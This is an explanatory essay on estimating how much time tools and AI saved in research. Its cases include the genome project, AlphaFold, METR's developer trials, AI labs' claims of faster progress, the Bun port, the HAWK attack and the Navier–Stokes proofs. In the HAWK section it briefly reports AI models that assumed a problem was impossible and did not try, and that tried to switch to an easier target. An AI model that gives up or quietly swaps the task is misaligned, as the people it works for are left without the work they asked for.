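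### How much time did the machines and the rival save?

The record supports only wide ranges for the time saved. In October 1998, about 2.8 billion bases remained to be sequenced, and the American agencies expected to do about two thirds of them. At the 1998 price of 50 cents a base, their share would have cost about $940 million. With $200 million a year, they could have paid for it by mid-2003 if they had spent the money on nothing else, or by early 2008 if half had gone to other work. On these assumptions, the fall in price after 1998 brought the finish forward by two months to five years.

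An estimate of two months is surely too low, because laboratories would have needed almost seven times their 1998 capacity from the first day. Five years is probably too high, because the older machines would have kept improving. The new machines were also only partly responsible for the lower price.

A reasonable estimate is that Celera brought the finished sequence forward by between zero and two and a half years. The upper end assumes that the public project would otherwise have finished in late 2005. The lower half seems more likely, because the public project was already far ahead of its 1993 goals. But without a rival to help justify the spending, a lack of money could have delayed the project past 2005. The time saved by Celera and the time saved by the machines can't be added together, because Celera's plan depended on the machines.

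Celera probably made more difference to the draft. Without it, the public project might have kept finishing one region at a time, and biologists would have waited longer for a rough version of most genes. But no plan from before Celera gives a date for such a draft, so we can't calculate how much sooner the June 2000 draft arrived because of Celera.

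## What can comparison groups and trends measure?

The evidence on the human genome comes from one project and its plans. When a tool reaches many researchers at different times, economists can compare researchers who have it with those who don't, as Williams did with the genes that Celera restricted.

Comparing the same people before and after they got the tool is risky, because other things will have changed too. It is also risky to compare users with non-users, since the laboratories that adopt a tool first may already be the most productive. A *difference-in-differences* estimate combines the two comparisons. Suppose some laboratories get a new instrument and others don't:

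| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with the instrument | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Laboratories without it | 80 | 100 | +20 |

The laboratories without the instrument also published more, so we credit it with only 50 − 20 = 30 extra papers a year.

This comparison assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Economists check whether the groups moved together before the tool arrived, but they can't check whether the groups would have continued to do so without it.

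"The same amount" could mean the same number of papers or the same percentage. The second group grew by 25%. If the first group would also have grown by 25% without the instrument, it would have reached 125 papers, so the instrument added 25 papers instead of 30. The choice matters much more when one group starts with far more papers than the other.

Sometimes only one field or country gets the tool, and no other is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Economists can then build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several others that didn't get the tool. They choose the weights so that the average matches the past of the field or country that did.

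| Papers a year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field that got the tool | 100 | 110 | 120 | 156 |
| Field A | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Field B | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 60% of A plus 40% of B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

Here the tool raised output by 26 papers, or 20%. This assumes that the mixture would have kept matching the treated field without the tool, and that the tool didn't affect fields A and B. The mixture could easily match the treated field for three years by luck, so a long history helps. Economists also repeat the comparison on fields that never got the tool, to see how large a gap appears by chance.

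### Email and a games sensor

BITNET was an early computer network that gave American universities email and file transfer. Universities joined at different times, with 3 connected in 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used those dates to study 16,495 papers in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. They checked, for each year, whether each of the 36,315 possible pairs of 270 universities wrote a paper together.

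Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, collaboration between them rose by 40% on average, or about 50% in the baseline regression. Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones nearby. It is a little surprising that nearby partners mattered so much, since the network made distance matter less, but Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email works best alongside meetings in person.

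The estimate would be wrong if universities tended to join just as they were expanding their engineering departments. But a growing department would probably also have collaborated more with universities that weren't yet connected, and those pairs are in the comparison group.

We can't tell from the study whether BITNET led to more research. The seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so any increase in joint papers had to mean fewer papers from single universities. Agrawal and Goldfarb say clearly that they measured a change in who worked with whom.

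Patents are closer to a measure of output. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in new teams. There was no such increase among company inventors without university connections or in patents unrelated to science. These comparisons are a useful check because a general boom in invention should have raised both.

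Another good opportunity came when hackers worked out how to use Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games, for other purposes. Motion sensing suddenly became much cheaper, for reasons that had little to do with the state of research on it. Teodoridis found in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* that teams then had less need for motion-sensing specialists, and that specialists from other areas could take part more easily.

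Something similar may have happened with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimated its effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists. The estimates declined from 2022 to 2024, perhaps because simpler versions of the software let biologists use it without computer scientists' help. A study that ended in 2022 would therefore have produced a different estimate from one that ended in 2024.

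### What AlphaFold did to research on proteins

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, is probably the most informative study of a research tool so far. It covers both the experimenters whose work AlphaFold might have replaced and the biologists who use the structures.

Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that experimenters uploaded between 2017 and early 2024, and found no slowdown. Uploads should have fallen if predictions were replacing experiments. Old projects alone don't explain the result, since over 60% of the uploads near the end of that period used data collected after July 2021.

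This is hard to reconcile with the 45–49% higher rate of submissions that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found among researchers who built on AlphaFold. If users had become that much more productive, total output should have risen noticeably unless there were few users. A likely explanation is that productive researchers were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, as a study cited by Hill and Stein found. The Innovation Growth Lab, which employs Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, describes the results as associations and acknowledges support from Google DeepMind for the work.

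AlphaFold changed how experimenters worked. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. The last step is faster if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative than for others. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, and more than half of the starting structures researchers reported for proteins without a close relative came from AlphaFold.

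AlphaFold made one step easier, but the number of structures did not visibly increase. We would expect this if the bottleneck was another step, such as growing the crystals. However, Hill and Stein had no comparison group for the total, so they could not rule out that output would have fallen without AlphaFold.

For the biologists who use structures, a natural comparison group is the roughly 8% of proteins in a curated database whose structures experimenters had already determined. The predictions added little for those proteins but were mostly new information for the rest. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted papers about each, leaving out papers that reported structures.

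At the start, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as unsolved ones, so there was little reason to expect both groups to gain the same number. Hill and Stein assumed instead that research on both would otherwise have grown at the same percentage rate, as it roughly had before 2021. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on solved ones. By 2024 the difference was 35–40%.

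These estimates depend on what counts as solved. If a protein counts whenever researchers had the structure of a fairly distant relative, the increase is only 7–17%. Hill and Stein also tried a different comparison, among short proteins, because DeepMind made no predictions for those with fewer than 15 amino acids, the links in a protein's chain. Research on short proteins with predictions rose about 14-fold relative to those without. The margin of error for 2024 alone ran from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

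Citation rates also give some reason to doubt that AlphaFold's effect was this large. If research on unsolved proteins was 35% higher in 2024 because of AlphaFold, then about a quarter of that year's papers on them were due to it. But only about 2% of all papers in the data cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers, and among papers on unsolved proteins the share was at most about 3%. Hill and Stein plausibly suggest that many users don't cite it. The citation rate was also about 50% higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones, as we would expect if AlphaFold caused the shift. Still, either uncited use was very common or something else contributed to the increase.

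The increase did not extend to early drug research. Hill and Stein looked at tests of whether candidate drugs bind to particular proteins, and found no significant shift towards proteins with unsolved structures. They suggest that researchers must first learn what a protein does and whether it matters in disease. If so, the missing structure wasn't what held this research back. The data are noisy, though, because only 1% of the proteins had any such tests on record.

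### More research, or different research?

A relative increase of 22%, near the middle of Hill and Stein's range, could mean very different things. Suppose that without AlphaFold there would have been 100 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones. Equal totals are roughly realistic, because there were over ten times as many unsolved proteins, but each solved one had many more papers.

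| What AlphaFold did | Solved | Unsolved | Ratio | Extra papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 10 papers from solved to unsolved proteins | 90 | 110 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Increased research only on unsolved proteins | 100 | 122 | 1.22 | 22 |
| Increased research on both | 110 | 134 | 1.22 | 44 |

Difference-in-differences gives 22% in each case. In the first case, the comparison group lost researchers because of the tool, so the estimate counts their move as growth. In the last case, the comparison group also benefited from the tool, and the method subtracted that benefit.

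Hill and Stein mostly describe their result as a change in the direction of research, which is the safer reading. The change may still be valuable, since biologists had neglected many of these proteins. But if researchers moved over from solved proteins, work on those proteins may now finish later than it otherwise would have.

### Extending the earlier trend

If there is no comparison group, we can extend the trend from before the tool arrived and count how many years early the new level came:

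years early = (new level − old level)/old yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so it came 95 years early.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, applied this method to 38 trends. It found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend. The researchers picked trends they thought might contain big jumps, so such events must be rarer in technology generally.

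Nuclear weapons are among the largest jumps, which AI Impacts puts at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The measure is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of an explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then jumped to about 4,500 in 1945. The rounded figures before the jump imply a doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, or 5,600 years, which is close to AI Impacts' figure. If we instead assume that explosives improved by a constant amount each year, the same jump is worth 3 million years.

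Neither number shows when people would have built a nuclear weapon without the Manhattan Project. Even without the stolen American design, the Soviet Union would probably have tested one by 1952. The trend describes chemical explosives, and gradual improvements to those would not have reached 4,500. A trend is a reasonable guide to when a result would have come without the tool only if people would have gone on making the same kind of progress.

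An estimate of how early something arrived can depend as much on the choice of trend curve as on the data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early. Grace notes that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterwards, which suggests that neither curve predicted ship sizes well.

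The estimate also depends on the measure chosen. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Jumps can also come from gradual progress that crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903 but couldn't cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when they beat the fastest liners by a factor of about four. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. A historian who looked only at crossing times would think that aircraft had improved abruptly in 1919.

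An important tool's effect may not show up in a trend at all. AI Impacts found that penicillin didn't put American deaths from syphilis even ten years ahead of their earlier trend. Most research programmes don't last much longer than ten years, so a saving of several years on one of them could be far too small for this method to detect.

### AlphaFold at CASP

Protein prediction has an unusually good record of progress because of CASP, a contest that began in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Teams predict the structures from the amino acid sequences, and the organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 on how many amino acids are close enough to the right place. They had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

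Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) showed the scores back to 2006 and described a decade without much progress. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, but the scores come from the contest's organisers, who tested every team on proteins whose structures the team hadn't seen.

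How early did the score of 90 come? If we take about 40 as the level in 2016, the answer depends almost entirely on the trend we assume:

| Assumed progress | Year of reaching 90 | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the decade to 2016 | never | no limit |
| 1 point a year from 2016 | 2066 | 46 |
| 2 points a year from 2016 | 2041 | 21 |
| 10 points a year from 2018, the pace since 2016 | 2021 | 1 |

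The last row includes the first AlphaFold in the trend, so it measures only how far AlphaFold 2 beat the pace set by its predecessor. The first three rows depend on the assumption that without DeepMind nobody would have made much use of modern machine learning methods on the problem. That is hard to believe, because after 2018 every team knew that these methods worked.

Rivals' progress gives some evidence of how much time DeepMind saved. According to VentureBeat, Meta used a language model to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins in November 2022, two years after AlphaFold 2's result. But DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, so Meta could learn from it, and two years is probably an underestimate. Observers at the 2020 contest were astonished, so they had expected the problem to remain unsolved for much longer. My rough guess is that DeepMind saved between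 two and ten years, but the contest scores alone can't narrow that range.

DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades determining. Estimating a tool's effect from a jump in a trend line credits the newest tool with the whole jump, including any part that came from data accumulated over many years.

### A billion years of PhD time

Google DeepMind published a much larger estimate than any of these on an early version of its website, which credited AlphaFold with potentially saving "up to one billion years of progress" and trillions of dollars. The figure in years assumes a five-year PhD for each of the 200 million structures in AlphaFold's database. At $100,000 per structure, they would cost $20 trillion.

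A later version of the website referred to hundreds of millions of "researcher-years", which at least makes clear that the unit is labour. Assuming four years per structure instead of five would give 800 million. Google DeepMind now claims hundreds of millions of years and only "millions of dollars", which would value a year of research at less than $10. A November 2025 article by the company said more carefully that the structures would take hundreds of millions of years to solve experimentally, which describes how slow experiments are without claiming that anybody was going to do them.

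The billion-year figure still appears in speeches. The University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* quotes Hassabis telling an audience there in March 2025 that it was like "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". A transcript of the lecture, *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI* (2025), also contains Hassabis's best argument against the figure. Hassabis said of less-studied organisms, such as certain plants, that "almost none of those structures would have been found and available otherwise".

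Hill and Stein's data include 61,638 structures uploaded between 2017 and early 2024, or about 8,500 a year. At that pace, even if every structure had been new, experimenters would have needed about 23,500 years to determine 200 million. They chose proteins that somebody had a reason to study and weren't trying to reach that total.

We can use the same pace to set an upper limit on the labour AlphaFold could have saved. If every experimental structure took five person-years, 8,500 a year would take 42,500 person-years. Had AlphaFold replaced all of this work from July 2021 to the end of 2026, it would have saved about 230,000 person-years, less than 1/4,000 of a billion. But experimenters went on determining structures as fast as before, at least up to early 2024, so AlphaFold hadn't replaced their work by then.

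The calculation also assumes the wrong alternative for many proteins. In the curated database that Hill and Stein used, 40% of proteins already had a close relative with an experimentally determined structure. A biologist who wanted a rough idea of a protein's shape could often have started from that relative instead of spending five years on experiments.

The other structures still have value. A biologist who looks up a plant protein that no one would ever have crystallised learns something new. But that is a gain in knowledge rather than time saved, and the way to measure it is by what biologists go on to discover.

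### Papers and finish dates

Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. It had found a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, but didn't know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for another protein, Tmem81, helped the team guess that Bouncer recognises sperm through three sperm proteins acting together. Experiments supported the idea, and the team published it in *Cell* in 2024.

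In Hill and Stein's data, this discovery counts as one new paper for each of eight proteins, or as an eighth of a paper for each. It would count the same whether AlphaFold had brought it forward by six months or ten years. To estimate the time saved, we would need to know what else the laboratory planned to try and whether anyone else was close to making the same discovery.

We could convert a rise in papers into years of growth, as economists do with national income. If research on unsolved proteins had been growing by 5% a year, an extra 22% would be about four years' growth. The yearly number of papers would then have reached its new level about four years early, but any particular discovery might not have come that much sooner.

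The Protein Data Bank records dates, and the median time from collecting the data to uploading a structure is 11 months. Researchers could compare how this interval changed after July 2021 for proteins with and without a close relative, which would give an estimate in months for one step. But if AlphaFold let people solve difficult proteins that they would once have abandoned, the average time could rise even though each project went faster.

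These methods also work best for narrow tools. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the period Hill and Stein studied. If it helped researchers working on solved and unsolved proteins equally, it didn't affect the estimate for AlphaFold, but then the same data can't be used to measure how much ChatGPT helped. A synthetic control couldn't measure that either if all the other fields were using chatbots too. To measure a tool that reaches everyone at once, researchers generally have to create the comparison group themselves by choosing at random who may use it.

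## How much time is AI saving in research now?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, created such a comparison group for programmers in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks that they expected to take an hour or two each, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, according to METR (2026). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

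Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The developers' mistake still matters, because many claims about AI in research are based on asking people how much faster they work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. It estimated that AI gave a speed-up of 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new ones, though the 4% was too small to distinguish from zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected a large gain.

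METR thinks these results are unreliable and probably too low, mainly because more developers refused to take part in a study that might make them work without AI. Suppose ten developers each have an hour's work, and AI cuts the hour to six minutes for two of them but does nothing for the rest. AI then reduces the total from 10 hours to 8.2. If those two refuse to take part, the trial finds no effect. This problem is likely to affect any trial of a popular research tool.

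Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on people's own estimates, which may be unreliable. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), people said that AI had doubled the value of their work in March 2026, and recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025. The first trial, which was running in March 2025, measured a slowdown, though for different people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The survey also asked about value, which can rise much less than speed if AI mostly helps with minor tasks.

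### From code to finished software

Two studies published in 2026 followed programmers for longer and counted what they produced. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. It counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The number per developer doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

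The evidence suggests that developers mostly didn't respond to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each pull request changed as many files as before, and the number of lines changed grew faster than the number of pull requests. The order was associated with a rise of only about 9%. Most of the gain came after each developer started using AI, and it took about nine months to reach a doubling.

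Some of the gain came from developers working more. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. At the level of AI use in April 2026, they made 1.8 times as many pull requests, or about 1.7 times as many per active day. Bug fixes rose most, by a factor of 2.6. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

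A pull request is only a step towards usable software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases.

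Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, meaning work that AI can't easily replace. People still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. With two equally weighted inputs and this elasticity, multiplying one input by 2.8 while the other stays fixed raises output by 24%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. The 24% is close to the measured 30%, but this is a rough check because commits are not the same thing as AI effort.

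Part of the gap may exist because agents commit more often than people do for the same amount of work, and because teams put more into each release.

The number of new apps in four large app stores also rose moderately, but people's total use of apps didn't. This could mean that the extra apps were worth little, or that people have only so many hours to spend on apps. In the second case, total use would stay flat even if every app were better and came out sooner.

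If releases stayed the same size and each team worked on one at a time, 30% more releases would mean each took 77% as long. A release that used to take ten months would arrive about ten weeks sooner. But if developers got the extra releases by running more projects at once, individual releases may not have arrived any sooner.

### What AI laboratories say about their own speed

AI companies use their best models to develop the next ones, often months before anyone else can use them. The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September 2026 it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). These are shares of the work as it is done now, with AI. To estimate the speed-up, we would need to know how long people would have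 taken to do Claude's share, and whether they would have done it at all.

Staff give much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (2026) also concluded that the staff survey in it gave little evidence, partly because the sample was small.

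Productivity is also hard to estimate from the amount of code written. A METR note on researcher uplift at Anthropic (2026) estimated from the growth in code that researchers had become about 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive, even if AI sped up unimportant code more than important code. The note also gave reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI may write twice as many lines to do the same job. It may also make people more than 20 times faster at writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. At 20 times faster, an hour spent on such code is worth one to four hours of ordinary programming.

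A laboratory can also speed up less than its researchers do, because research needs computing power as well as people's work. If the two have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, making researchers 2.5 times as productive without adding computing power increases research output by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. That could explain why Anthropic, in the system card describing its Mythos model's abilities and risks, put the overall gain "well short of" a factor of 2.

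Later estimates were higher. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In a private version of the report, it called a speedup of more than 2x plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

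### Separating AI from people and computing power

METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests of AI models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included unreleased models.

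METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the acceleration. It also had data on staff numbers and the efficiency of algorithms, and interviewed about 15 employees. It then guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The guess is that Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI made progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times faster. A year of progress would otherwise have taken about 19 months, a saving of seven months. METR said it would not be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3, which would mean savings of about three or 14 months if AI's share is still 80%.

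The seven months are the gain over the AI help researchers already had in 2024 and 2025, not over working without AI.

The estimate could be wrong for several reasons. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can mark, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier ones. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, or its recorded scores may have been too low. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing that evidence could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according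 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In December, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which plots the *pretraining loss* of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't reflect the second stage, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

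McCandlish concludes that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not just more computing power. This doesn't show who made the progress, because people, AI or both together may have thought of the algorithms. Either way, they needed computing power to test them.

At OpenAI, pretraining loss suggests a much larger acceleration. The company has published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February, about seven times faster. Six months of progress at the new rate would have taken three and a half years at the old one, so the latest models came about three years early. Anthropic's index gives a factor of about two for a similar period. Training much larger models could also have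 produced the acceleration at OpenAI, with or without AI's help.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

It is easier to date a single result than to measure a laboratory's general pace. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust. This took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs its team, and that much of the work used a version of Claude that was not yet public.

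The port took 11 days by one measure, but its duration depends on what counts as finished. On 9 May, six days into the work, the new version already passed 99.8% of Bun's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using it on 17 June, more than six weeks after the start. Willison (2026) found on 19 July that the latest stable release of Bun dated from 12 May, before Bun switched to the new version. Measured to its first stable release, the port therefore took at least 11 weeks.

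Sumner wanted to stop worrying about crashes, many of which came from the way Bun handled memory, as Willison explains. The next-best alternative to the rewrite was probably to keep fixing those crashes one at a time in Zig. The time saved is then the extra time it would have taken to make Bun equally reliable that way, which nobody has estimated. The time a team would have needed to translate the code by hand is the wrong comparison, because nobody had planned to do that. Even on 9 May, Sumner said there was a "very high chance" of throwing the new code away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, whose larger line count presumably refers to the Rust version.

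Five years of human work had also made the job unusually suitable for AI. Sumner had started writing Bun in April 2021, and by 2026 the old code specified almost exactly what the new code had to do. Thousands of lines of tests could show where the new code failed. A team designing a new program has no such code or tests to work from. Nobody else was competing to port Bun, so a rival would not have delivered the same result soon afterwards.

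### Attacking HAWK in 60 hours

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them. Its designers built it to resist future quantum computers, and experts had been reviewing it for two years as a possible American standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The designers withdrew it the next day.

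Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to develop and check the attack. The ratio of two years to 60 hours, about 290, isn't a speed-up factor, because the reviewers didn't spend two years on this one attack and most of them probably had other jobs. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) mentions an earlier candidate that researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop. That hour was the time taken to run the attack, after people had spent years looking for one.

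The failed search is some evidence of when people would have found the flaw. If all we know about how hard it was to find is that experts had missed it for two years, and we assume they would have kept looking at the same rate, a common rule of thumb gives even odds that they would have missed it for at least two more years. It also gives a one in four chance that they would have found it within eight months, and a one in four chance that they would have taken more than six years.

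So two years is a reasonable middle estimate of the time saved, but the range is very wide. The estimate is too high if more experts would have started examining HAWK as it came closer to becoming a standard, and too low if they would have lost interest once it passed its reviews.

The human part of the 60 hours was small, but it may have been necessary, because a less persistent user with the same model might have found nothing. The Quantum Insider reports that the researcher mostly managed the project and checked calculations, and didn't supply expertise in cryptography. Willison quotes prompts in which the researcher complains that models assumed the problem was impossible and didn't try. In other prompts, the researcher refuses to let the model switch to an easier target.

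No other team seems to have been close to finding the same attack in July. But other companies were developing models of similar ability, and one of those might have found it within months. Removing Mythos Preview would then have delayed the discovery by a few months, while removing all such models could have delayed it by years.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official version of the problem allows such a force.

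About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. A computer then took 17 hours to check it. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote for all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. A little under half of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes.

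People also guided the agents' work. They first gave the agents easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. About 100 agents solved the Euler question in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

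Mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a way to make flows break down by applying a force, which most experts had left out of the problem. About a year before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, began using the method, with help from AI models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, according to Scientific American.

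Credit for the step from there to Navier–Stokes is disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started only after hearing about this unpublished work, and that hardly anyone else was approaching the prize problem through a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, though Buckmaster doesn't claim to know whether OpenAI used the drafts.

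OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted it to start on 1 September, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says it gave different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without a force, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

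The dispute affects the estimate of time saved even if OpenAI is right on every point. OpenAI believed a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, which gave it a reason to spend millions of dollars on them that week. The rumour was wrong about what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved, but without their work OpenAI might have started later.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own Navier–Stokes proof, according to a description that month by the mathematician Terence Tao. It needs no outside force, but it still answers the official question, which allows a force of zero. If they would have finished on the same day without OpenAI's proof, OpenAI's agents brought the answer forward by 11 weeks. But they had been able to read OpenAI's proof by November, which may have helped them. They may also have lost time to the dispute, or have chosen the version without a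 force because OpenAI had already solved the version with one.

We can't infer from those 11 weeks how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, and they proved a different version of the result. Both sides also had much better models in the summer of 2026 than anyone had a year earlier.

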